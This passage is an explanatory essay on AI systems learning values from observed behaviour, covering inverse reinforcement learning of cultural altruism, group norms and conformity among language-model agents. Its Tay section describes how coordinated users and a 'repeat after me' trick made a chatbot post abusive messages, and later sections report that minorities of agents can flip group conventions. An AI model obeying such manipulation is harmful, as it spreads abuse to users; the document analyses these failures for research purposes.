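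The danger is greater if the machine is 99% sure and wrong. Turner says Russell partly addresses this by making sure that the true preferences are among the machine's hypotheses, and by letting it add features that nobody thought of at first. Turner's deeper complaint is that too many parts have to be right at once. The machine needs a good model of human mistakes and of people's beliefs. It also has to pick out the right human within its own model of the world, which keeps changing as it learns. If it picks out something slightly different, it will serve the "preferences" of something other than that person.

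Turner preferred a machine that predicts how highly a person would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He expected errors in those predictions to make the machine less useful without turning it against people. A commenter objected that someone would still have to define what it means to think about an action at length, so this design might be no more robust. Turner answered that the designs should be compared by how they fail.

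AssistanceZero offers some evidence for Russell's view. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant with an imperfect model of human players, and it still helped real ones. But a wrong guess in Minecraft only misplaces a few blocks, so the experiment is a weak test of Turner's worry about mistakes that people can't undo.

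## Observing one cultural group in the University of Washington altruism experiment

Russell wants machines to model each person's preferences separately, while Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, work with groups. They argue that an AI system should learn the values of the culture it operates in. They tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could learn one such value, altruism, from two groups of people in the United States. Altruism here means giving up something of one's own to help others.

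### Learning values as a child does

The University of Washington researchers start from the fact that cultures disagree about what is acceptable, while companies offer much the same AI system everywhere. La Nación's *Los LLM como ChatGPT suelen priorizar los valores morales occidentales* reports an example of this problem from 2024, when researchers asked three OpenAI models to answer a morality questionnaire as the "average citizen" of each of 48 countries and compared the answers with those of more than 90,000 people. The models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries such as Australia and underestimated those of several others, including Morocco and Nigeria. Those models are several generations old, so current ones may do better.

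A child who sees people share food comes to connect sharing with something good, without anyone giving her a list of her culture's values. Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that the brain learns social norms with the same reward systems it uses for other kinds of learning. IRL also infers rewards from observed behaviour, so they see it as a way for a machine to learn as a child does. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, co-author Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist, says that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". Senior author Rajesh Rao suggests in the same announcement that a company could fine-tune a model on one culture's values before releasing it in that culture.

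The comparison with children is limited. ERR's *Laste areng sõltub kultuurist* describes a study of more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in five countries, who played games about dividing sweets. In every country the younger children acted mostly in their own interest, and local customs began to shape their behaviour at about eight. By then a child has spent years around other people and has heard them explain themselves, whereas the program in Oliveira and colleagues' experiment learned from one minute of each person's play.

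It is also unclear how far a machine needs to share a culture's values to serve people well. Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, gives the example of teachers in Seattle and East Asia who ask an AI system how to improve their interactions with students. Good advice would differ because their students expect different things from a teacher, but the system only has to know about those expectations. Russell's robot likewise learns to make breakfast for a person without taking on the person's desire for it. Oliveira and colleagues' program, however, adopts the reward it infers, so it acts generously if it learns from generous people.

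### Two kitchens and a bridge

The experiment used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs work in neighbouring kitchens. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl when the soup is ready, and delivers it for 10 points. Each round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the right has to walk much further for onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup.

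Participants didn't know that the other chef was a program. In Rounds 1 and 3 they had the easier kitchen, and the program called for help with an exclamation mark whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2 they had the harder kitchen, and a random half of them played with a program that left onions for them, while the other half played with one that never did.

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 US adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, a term they use for anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. Earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more inclined to put the group's harmony and other people's welfare first, so the researchers expected them to share more. In Round 1 they did:

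| Group | Participants | Onions shared per soup delivered | Standard deviation | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 190 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 77.9% |
| Latino | 110 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 51.8% |

A gap this large would be unlikely if the groups did not differ (p < 0.001). However, the measure depends on cooking speed as well as generosity. A player who gives away one onion and delivers one soup scores 1, while a faster player who gives away one onion and delivers four soups scores 0.25.

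People who shared also lost only points, because their pay did not depend on how many soups they delivered. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if sharing cost real money.

The researchers also didn't ask participants what they believed or intended. Someone who left an onion on the bridge may have felt sorry for the other chef, hoped for a favour in return, or wanted the exclamation marks to stop. No replication or direct reply seems to have appeared by October 2026, but Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, criticises the general assumption that a machine can infer values from behaviour. She uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a quick contraction of the eyelid, which could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. To tell which, an observer has to know the intention and the social setting.

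Anthropologists learn such things by living with people for one to three years, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical here. A machine could still use other evidence besides a record of movements, such as people's explanations of what they did. The experiment shows that a program can learn how often people share, but not that it has learned why they do.

### How the program learned a group's reward

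Oliveira and colleagues trained their programs on Round 1 only. They cut the play into 2,958 short traces, each of which begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when she puts it on the bridge or in her own pot. Of these, 476 ended at the bridge. They made one set from the Latino participants' traces and another from the White participants'. For comparison, they made two more sets, one in which every onion went to the bridge and one in which none did.

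These totals seem inconsistent with the sharing rates. If 2,482 onions went into pots, participants made at most 827 soups and gave away at least 0.58 onions per soup overall, more than double either group's average. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It may partly come from how the researchers averaged over players and counted those who delivered no soup.

The program describes each moment of the game with 18 numbers:

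| What the numbers record | How many |
|---|---|
| The chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| The direction the chef is facing | 4 |
| Where the chef is on the shortest path to the stove with an onion | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge, in the pot, in the chef's hands or in the other chef's hands | 4 |

A small neural network turns these numbers into a single reward. Oliveira and colleagues trained it with a version of maximum entropy IRL, which adjusts the reward until a simulated policy behaves like the people. This version compares how often the policy and the people visit each state of the game, and adjusts the network instead of a list of feature weights.

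For example, if Latino participants put onions on the bridge more often than the simulated chef does, the reward for an onion on the bridge goes up. After training, both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot. The Latino group's function assigned a higher value than the White group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef having an onion.

Being able to read off such values is an advantage over a large language model, whose behaviour is harder to trace to particular features. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that operators could check the values regularly as the system keeps learning. But operators can check only the features that somebody put in. The children's study found that older children among the Shuar, an Indigenous people in Ecuador, put particular weight on not wasting resources. None of the 18 numbers records waste, so a program that watched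 Shuar players could not directly represent that concern.

To compare the programs, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when taking an onion to the bridge / average reward per step when taking an onion to the pot

The researchers rescaled the rewards to a common range, then divided the average reward for steps to the bridge by the average reward for steps to the pot. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. The program trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, White and never-sharing programs. The ratio measures the reward each program learned, not how many onions it gives away.

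### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues point out that a program that copied each group's moves would also have reproduced the group's average behaviour, so they ran two tests of whether the inferred rewards carried over to new situations.

In the first, they rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the Latino reward function gave a higher sharing ratio than the White one in all six.

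This shows that the learned rewards still distinguish the groups when the kitchen layout changes. It is weak evidence about the groups, because every kitchen used the same two reward functions, and the one that gave more credit for sharing was always likely to produce more of it. Oliveira and colleagues report no human play in the new layouts. People who share when the bridge is close might stop when it is far away, and the two groups might differ in how quickly they stop.

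### From onions to money

In the second test, the program starts with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbour starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have expenses of 1 unit (probability 0.8) or 2 units (probability 0.2), and the program either keeps its money or gives away 1 unit. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the program receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the neighbour receives 2.

On average, the program earns 10 / 8 = 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare. The neighbour earns 0.25 and also spends 1.2, so it soon runs out without help.

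The program gets a reward of 1 for having money itself, plus a smaller reward, w, if the neighbour has money. It loses 1 point whenever its own balance falls to 0. The weight w comes from the cooking game and is 0.08 for the White program and 0.27 for the Latino one. A step without money therefore leaves the program 2 points worse off, since it takes the penalty and misses the reward of 1. To make up for that, its gifts would have to give the neighbour 25 extra steps with money under the White weight (2 / 0.08), but only about 7 under the Latino weight (2 / 0.27).

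The Latino program did give more often. Both programs tended to give more when they had plenty and when the neighbour had run out. The results held when Oliveira and colleagues made the task longer or changed the probabilities of the expenses.

The researchers, not the program, made the link from onions to money. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource", then carried the two values over. They dropped the feature for an onion on the bridge, the most direct sign of giving. One version had a weight of 0.27 and the other 0.08, so it is unsurprising that the first gave more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the link by hand, and name learning such general features from data as future research.

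No people played the donation task, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given away more money than the White participants, let alone whether they would have cared more than three times as much about the neighbour, as the two weights imply. Oliveira and colleagues say that if people's choices didn't match the programs', the programs would be culturally misaligned. They cite Cronk's finding that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing the same game differently can change what people do, switching from onions to money could too.

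Rao says in the university's announcement that he expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture. He may be right, but this test can't show it, because people did the hardest part of the generalisation.

### How different the two groups were

The groups' averages differ by 0.10 onions per soup, or about 0.4 standard deviations. People within each group differed from one another much more than that. Guessing that each participant shared their ethnic group's average, instead of the overall average of about 0.18 onions per soup, would reduce the typical error by only about 2%.

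The averages also describe few individuals well. In both groups, the standard deviation is larger than the average, and nobody can share fewer than zero onions. This suggests that many people shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot.

Part of the gap may come from gender. Men shared more than women in Round 1, and the proportion of men was more than twice as high in the Latino group. Oliveira and colleagues put the difference between men and women at "about 10%". If that means 0.10 onions per soup, the different gender balance alone would produce a gap of about 0.26 × 0.10, or 0.03, roughly a quarter of the total. Oliveira and colleagues found that the Latino participants still shared significantly more after controlling for age, gender and political orientation. But they don't describe adjusting the training traces in this way, so the larger share of men probably affected what the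 "Latino" program learned.

The difference between the Latino and White groups was statistically significant only in Round 1, when the Latino average was 1.7 times the White average. Participants who received help in Round 2 roughly doubled their own sharing in Round 3, while those who received none barely changed theirs. That doubling is larger than the Round 1 difference between the groups. A program that observes people just after someone has helped them may therefore attribute their generosity to their culture when it owes more to the help they received.

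These points don't refute the group difference, which fits with earlier research. A small average difference can matter to a system that serves millions of people, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

### Who defines the group?

Oliveira and colleagues grouped people by ethnicity, but their data would have supported other divisions. They report that the effect of gender was twice the size of the difference between the two ethnic groups. They could have used the same method to train one program on men and another on women, and would probably have found a wider gap. Few people would conclude that men and women should have assistants that differ in generosity. The researchers chose to treat the ethnic difference as a culture to respect and the gender difference as something to control for, and the data did not require that choice.

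"Latino" is a broad label. It covers both someone who moved from Guatemala last year and someone whose great-grandparents left Argentina, and many of these people might not see themselves as sharing a culture. All the participants also lived in the same country and used the same few websites for paid online studies, so the experiment can't show how the method would work with groups that live further apart.

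Schmer-Galunder asks why machine learning researchers should have the authority to interpret other people's values, since technical skill doesn't bring an understanding of what things mean in another culture. She admits that her own field, anthropology, has a bad record here. Anthropologists built many of their concepts while working for colonial administrations and imposed categories on communities that had no part in creating them. She wants communities affected by AI to have more authority over how their values are interpreted.

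That would help with some mistakes. Latino participants could say whether handing over an onion counts as generosity or ordinary politeness, and whether "Latino" is a useful category at all. But it doesn't settle who speaks for the community. If a company consults its elders or its best-known organisations, the machine may learn a version of the culture that younger or less well-connected members don't share.

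### What happens to people who disagree with their group

The training method learns one reward function per group and treats departures from it as noise. Suppose 10 members of a community share every onion and the other 90 never share. If everyone handles the same number of onions, one onion in ten is shared in their pooled traces. A community whose 100 members each share one onion in ten could produce the same traces. The 18 numbers don't identify the player, so the program can't distinguish a committed minority from a whole community that shares now and then.

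In the first community, the learned average doesn't match anyone's preferences. This would do little harm if the program only played a cooking game with its own onions. But an assistant that relied on the average to handle its users' money would give too little for the 10 who want to share everything, and would give away money that the other 90 want to keep.

*A new way to teach AI cultural values* (San Diego State University, 2026) reports that the researchers want such systems to recognise context and stay flexible, without categorising individuals or reinforcing stereotypes. The experiment doesn't yet show how to do that, because each program learned from a group label and nothing else about the person.

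Penn State researchers compared more than 1,500 AI-generated personas with real people of similar backgrounds and found that the personas overemphasised racial markers and reduced complex identities to stereotypes. This gives some reason to worry about IRL, though the evidence is indirect because the language models behind the personas learned from text and not by IRL. Both methods can present what is typical of a group as if it were true of each member.

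An average can also misrepresent what a group values, even if all its members behave alike, because people often fall short of their own norms, the rules they expect one another to follow. Most people in a community might think that a good neighbour shares, but still keep their onions when time is short. Oliveira and colleagues measured what people did, so their program would treat the amount people shared as the amount they thought they should share.

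### People who belong to several groups

A Latina player belongs to the ethnic group that shared more and to the gender that shared less. The two averages suggest different levels of generosity, and we can't tell from either how she would play. Training a separate program for each combination of traits becomes impractical as traits are added. The study's two ethnic groups, two genders and three political leanings already make 12 combinations, with an average of 25 participants each. Adding age, religion or region would leave many combinations with no participants to learn from.

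It may be better to use group data as a first guess that the machine quickly revises as it observes the individual. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another are givers, who share half their onions, while everyone else shares one in twenty. If a new user shares two of her first three onions, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is a giver from 40% to 97% if she belongs to the first group, and from 20% to 93% if she belongs to the second, so her group hardly affects the estimate by then. For someone who belongs to both groups, the machine could start anywhere between the two guesses and soon reach much the same answer.

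This works only if the machine can watch each person for a while and has a way to learn from individuals. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that first learns what each value means in a particular setting, and then how much weight each individual gives it. The researchers have tested it only in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through a road network. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that starts from people's preferences and finds groups without relying on labels such as ethnicity.

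A robot that learns about individuals still needs to learn group norms. In a hospital waiting room, for example, it can't follow a different queueing rule for every patient, so it has to learn what people there expect of one another. But a group's customs can be unjust. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a program trained by their method could learn a group's prejudices along with its generosity, and they suggest filtering what it learns and does.

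## Observing a community whose norms are harmful

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that talked like a young American. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 24 hours, Tay was posting racist, sexist and xenophobic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

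Tay learned from whoever chose to write to it. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to make Tay respond inappropriately. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and took responsibility. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

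Some of Tay's worst posts involved no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that anyone who tweeted "repeat after me" could get Tay to repost the message that followed. Tay's other posts did not express consistent views. Within 15 hours, it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also written "I love feminism now".

### Three routes to a harmful lesson

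A machine can learn harmful behaviour from people who want the harm, from people who dislike it but comply under pressure, or from a small hostile group that supplies much of its data, as Tay's attackers did. Imagine three towns where most of the available footage shows shopkeepers turning away an ethnic minority. In the first, the shopkeepers despise the minority. In the second, they fear a boycott if they serve everyone. In the third, nearly all of them serve everyone, but a few bigots post hundreds of videos of themselves refusing.

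In the town of bigots, a machine that infers a preference for discrimination is correct, and the problem is what to do with that preference. One answer is Harsanyi's proposal to leave out malicious preferences when adding up everyone's preferences. In the other two towns, the machine is wrong about what most people want.

The hostile minority's advantage comes from counting messages instead of people. Suppose 950 ordinary users send a chatbot two messages each, while 50 hostile users send 200 each. The hostile users are 5% of the people but write 10,000 of the 11,900 messages, or 84%. Weighting each user equally would reduce their share to 5%, though they could raise it again by opening more accounts.

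### A fine for fairness

Pressure is harder to correct for, because everyone in the town may behave the same way. Suppose a shopkeeper values treating customers fairly at 1 and discriminating at 0. Whenever she treats them fairly, her neighbours take their business elsewhere, which costs her 3. Fair treatment is then worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her. With β = 1, the probability that she discriminates is

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 1 / 1.135 ≈ 0.88

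A machine that doesn't know about the fine infers her preferences from the fact that she discriminates 88% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.88 / 0.12 is about 2, so it concludes that she prefers discriminating by 2, when she actually prefers fairness by 1. More footage only makes the machine more confident in this wrong conclusion. Watching her neighbours doesn't help either if they face the same fine.

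Given the size of the fine, the machine can add the 3 back and recover her true preference. If it estimates the fine at only 1, it still infers that she prefers discriminating. Its estimate must be above 2 for it to infer that she prefers not to. Overestimating the fine can make the machine mistake a real bigot for a reluctant conformist.

The machine therefore needs evidence about the fine that doesn't come from her conduct in the shop. It could watch her where nobody can punish her, and where she would discriminate only 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%, of the time. But if she suspects that her neighbours will see the recording, the fine applies there too.

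The neighbours may not want the norm either. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that people can follow a social norm only for practical reasons, such as avoiding punishment, without endorsing it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that people also learn how to punish by watching others do it. So a town could punish fairness even if every resident privately preferred to be fair. A machine that added up the residents' apparent preferences would then find strong support for discrimination.

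### How norms differ from preferences

Norms differ from preferences in that they belong to a group rather than a person. A driver may not care which side of the road her country drives on, but she cares a great deal that everyone drives on the same side. Norms also tend to prohibit actions. A reward function ranks every possible way of spending an afternoon in the park, but a norm against littering rules out a few and allows the rest.

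A cautious builder might want a machine to learn norms, because a machine that had learned what people forbid could be useful before it learned everything they value. Learning norms also seems feasible, since children manage it. Some norms can be inferred from people's surroundings. A clean carpet, for example, suggests that people in the house don't walk on it in muddy shoes.

A capable machine pursuing a goal may find a harmful action that no norm forbids, because nobody has been able to do it before. Norms also change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on old children's stories could perpetuate ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned.

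Behaviour alone may not even show whether a norm exists. Everyone in a street may carry an umbrella because it is raining, without expecting the others to carry one. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents playing a game about contributing to a common good, argues that researchers also have to find out what the agents expect of each other. The same applies to the shopkeepers, whose expectations about their neighbours explain conduct that their own wishes don't.

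### Why groups enforce pointless rules

Many norms have no obvious practical benefit. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, and "silly" if it doesn't. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An IRL program might work out which steps make an arrow fly and skip the others. It would then make good arrows but break the community's rules. The Awá mock the one man who makes extra-long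 arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to show how silly rules might help a group. Its members meet in pairs, one as a possible victim and the other as a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if he breaks it, but silly rules don't affect the victim either way. At each meeting, punishers give up a small amount to show that they would punish. Leaving that loss aside, belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers.

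The researchers ran 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of this, silly rules were only a burden. In another test, 60% were still punishers, but members were as unsure of this as if they had met only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Meeting one more non-punisher would lower a member's estimate from 60% to 1.2 / 3, or 40%, and the member might then leave a group that was worth staying in.

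Silly rules gave members more chances to see who would punish, at little risk to themselves. With a low signalling cost and nine silly interactions for every important one, about 75% of groups survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members. When the researchers cut the share of punishers to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was the better outcome because members were now better off leaving than staying.

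A machine that overlooks the difference between the two kinds of rule may expect dress codes to be as similar from place to place as rules against dangerous driving. It may also treat all enforced rules as equally important when it can't follow them all. A robot evacuating a burning house should break the rule against shoes indoors rather than leave someone behind.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to learn to enforce rules while foraging in a simulated world where one kind of berry was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when others punished them for eating it, because the punishment made the connection easier to learn. Adding a second taboo, against a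 harmless berry, raised the group's overall returns further, because enforcing it helped the agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general.

Neither study includes a rule like the one the shopkeeper faces, which hurts other people when someone obeys it. But the same habits of enforcement could support such a rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. So a machine can't infer from people's enforcement of a rule that the rule is good for them.

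### Do language models pick up bad conventions?

Recent experiments have tested whether groups of language-model agents form conventions, and how easily a minority can change them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and asked each to choose a letter. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last few rounds and wasn't told it was in a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on one letter, even when individual agents began with no preference.

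The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48. Critics argued that the models could be repeating patterns from their training data. The researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds by citing the tipping points and the biases that groups developed when individuals had none. Either way, the experiments used harmless letters as conventions, and the models are now old.

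De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used political and social opinions, along with a few trivial ones such as cats versus dogs. They gave an agent a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which of two it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the answers mostly fitted one formula, which can be written as

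P(first opinion) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2k × (m + h)))

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, h is the model's own leaning, and k is how strongly it responds to m and h together. This is the Boltzmann formula with the crowd's opinion added to the agent's own, similar to how the fine changes the value of fairness to the shopkeeper.

Suppose k = 2 and h = 0.2, a mild leaning towards the first opinion. If the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion about 69% of the time. If 90% of the others hold the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the agent picks the first only about 8% of the time. According to the formula, such a group would settle with about 94% of its members supporting the second opinion, even though they lean towards the first.

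De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. In one test, they added 35 agents with fixed views to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. When the topic was renewable energy, adding 225 such agents had no lasting effect. They call a stuck group "misaligned", but this means only that the group has gone against its own leaning, and that leaning could be harmful. The prompt also gave agents little information besides other agents' views.

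Favouritism is closer to the shopkeeper's case. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups share out points over ten rounds. Conformity to observed behaviour explained the agents' favouritism better than loyalty to the group did. They extended that behaviour to strangers with the same label, unless the model could track individual reputations, which then mattered more.

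Good conduct also spreads. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents based on the Qwen model contributed nothing to a common pool when grouped only with each other. When grouped with four cooperative models under an elected manager, they cooperated every time. Without a manager, cooperative peers helped only to a limited extent.

An agent may follow a group because it thinks the group is probably right, or because it wants to avoid conflict and gain acceptance. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) designed tasks to separate these motives and found signs that language models conform to avoid conflict and gain acceptance. They also found that small changes in the social setting might control whom a model conforms to, which a few malicious users could exploit.

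None of these experiments shows agents adopting a seriously cruel norm from a community, but they do show that a model's behaviour when tested alone poorly predicts its behaviour in a group.

### Filters

Oliveira and colleagues suggested filtering what a culturally trained program learns and does. In Tay's case, one filter could have blocked abusive messages before the chatbot learned from them, and another could have blocked its own abusive posts.

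Both filters need somebody to decide what counts as abuse, and a list of forbidden remarks covers only the problems its writers have thought of. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reports that Microsoft's engineers stopped Tay from making racist and sexist remarks. But when the company accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March, it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Filtering the data can also determine in advance what the machine infers. If a filter deletes every act of discrimination from the shopkeeper's record, the machine sees only fair treatment and infers that she prefers it. It would infer the same about a committed bigot who was fair once a month. The filter may make the machine behave better, but the preference it learns comes from the people who wrote the filter. Filtering also removes the machine's evidence that anyone in the town is being mistreated.

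Perhaps a machine could instead learn to distinguish good social influence from bad. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested a version of this idea on questions with known answers. A model answered a question, was shown that a panel of peers disagreed, and answered again. Changing a right answer was harmful and changing a wrong one was beneficial, so a filter could separate the two only by detecting whether the first answer was right.

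Hu looked for that knowledge in the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to their answers, and their internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. One filter caught about 95% of the harmful changes, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

Changing what the models were shown beforehand worked better. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one. By analogy, it might help if a machine that is learning a town's norms also observes the few shopkeepers who serve everyone. But Hu could check the models' answers against an answer key, and there is no agreed key for norms.

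### Moral guard rails

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a machine with no moral principles of its own learns good norms only if it is lucky with its data. Olson proposes giving the machine a few basic principles, such as the worth of every human being, and having it check what it learns against them. If a troll then tells the machine to hate an ethnic group, it can record that some people hold this view without adopting it.

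The approach relies on distinguishing morality from convention. A convention, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, depends on what other people do and expect, while a moral rule, such as not killing people, holds even when an authority says otherwise. Psychologists test whether children see the difference by asking them whether an act would be acceptable if someone in charge allowed it, or in another time or place.

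Olson proposes a similar test for machines. Researchers would train a system on ordinary examples of right and wrong, question it, and then train it on examples with the judgements reversed. The reversed examples should change its views on conventions but not its moral views. The system should also be able to trace its moral judgements to its principles. Olson reports no results, but the test fits Tay's problem well, since a hostile minority supplies this kind of reversed data.

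In the shopkeeper's town, a machine following a principle of equal worth would reject the norm no matter how many people enforced it. It would not need to work out whether the residents were bigots or merely afraid.

It is hard to separate conventions from moral rules. An outsider might call the colour of an arrow's feathers a convention, but for the Awá, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the Awá's arrow-making rules as moral principles. Olson offers several moral theories as starting points without choosing between them. One counts sanctity and authority among the foundations of morality, along with care and fairness. A machine that used all of these foundations might protect the feather rule, and perhaps some forms of discrimination.

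The standard of harm therefore comes from whoever writes the principles. Olson takes this objection seriously and compares it to the complaint that a rule isn't right just because God commands it. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. That is plausible, but they also leave more to interpretation. As Olson acknowledges, a machine still has to learn what counts as harming someone, and it may learn that from the same town.

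Some developers now use written principles in training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written charter. Outsiders can examine and dispute a published charter more easily than a set of training examples, but the developer still decides what goes in it.

### Learning from approval and blame

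A machine could also learn from how people react to each other's conduct. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a set of rough notes posted on a forum, suggests letting each community's feedback keep adjusting its own model. Weaker feedback from all of humanity would stop any community's model from drifting too far. Blame can reveal norms that people believe in but don't live up to. If everyone drops litter but scolds others for it, the scolding shows they have a norm against it.

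In the shopkeeper's town, a machine that treats blame as a guide to right and wrong learns worse values than it would from her actions alone. She is fair 12% of the time, which is at least some evidence of another view, but her neighbours punish her whenever she is fair. If the machine instead treats the blame as pressure on her, it has found the missing fine and can infer that she prefers fairness. The builder has to choose between these interpretations because the same evidence supports both.

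Feedback from the rest of the world might overrule the town, but according to the notes, a majority can be wrong too, and such a system could punish people for unpopular views. Someone who decides that eating meat is wrong, when 90% of people disagree, should still be able to get help thinking it through. People may also blame others for doing something unfamiliar. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is a simple reaction to the unfamiliar, which tends to make people uncomfortable and unfriendly. If so, people would blame the first shopkeeper to serve everyone partly because nobody had done it before.

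A machine that learns from blame also has to work out which action people are blaming. Wynn and colleagues tested this by adding a small language model as a newcomer to a group that discussed difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and refused to share its reasoning with a newcomer that broke the rule. Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with help from a much stronger model. Adding a component for inferring norms helped considerably, but the results varied with the rule and the model.

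The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits as well as the rule, and often copied the habits more frequently than they followed the rule. Components that compared accepted answers with rejected ones reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In another test, the researchers limited answers to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Most of the newcomers kept copying, and their accuracy and rule-following fell sharply. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

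The experiment used invented, harmless rules, so it doesn't show how readily a model would adopt a cruel one. But a system that can't tell an enforced rule from a habit would have trouble detecting the shopkeeper's fine. It might see her greet each customer, turn some away and close at six, without learning which of these her neighbours would punish her for changing.

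## Observing a mixed crowd and sorting it by goal or skill

Wynn and colleagues' newcomers had trouble separating a group's rule from the habits of its members. A machine that watches a mixed crowd has the same problem and a wider one, because people may want different things, or want the same thing but differ in how well they pursue it. If the machine pools their behaviour and fits one reward function to it, that function may not describe any of them.

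### Three routes

Suppose three roads lead to the same town, each with a score for speed and a score for scenery.

| Route | Speed | Scenery | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Coast road | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Valley road | 6 | 6 | 0% |

Half the drivers want speed and half want scenery, and the valley road is everyone's second choice. Now a machine fits a single linear reward to all of them by maximum entropy IRL. The two halves mirror each other, so speed and scenery get the same weight, w. The motorway and the coast road are then worth 10w each and the valley road 12w, and the machine predicts that the share of drivers on the valley road will be

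e^(12w) / (2e^(10w) + e^(12w)) = e^(2w) / (2 + e^(2w))

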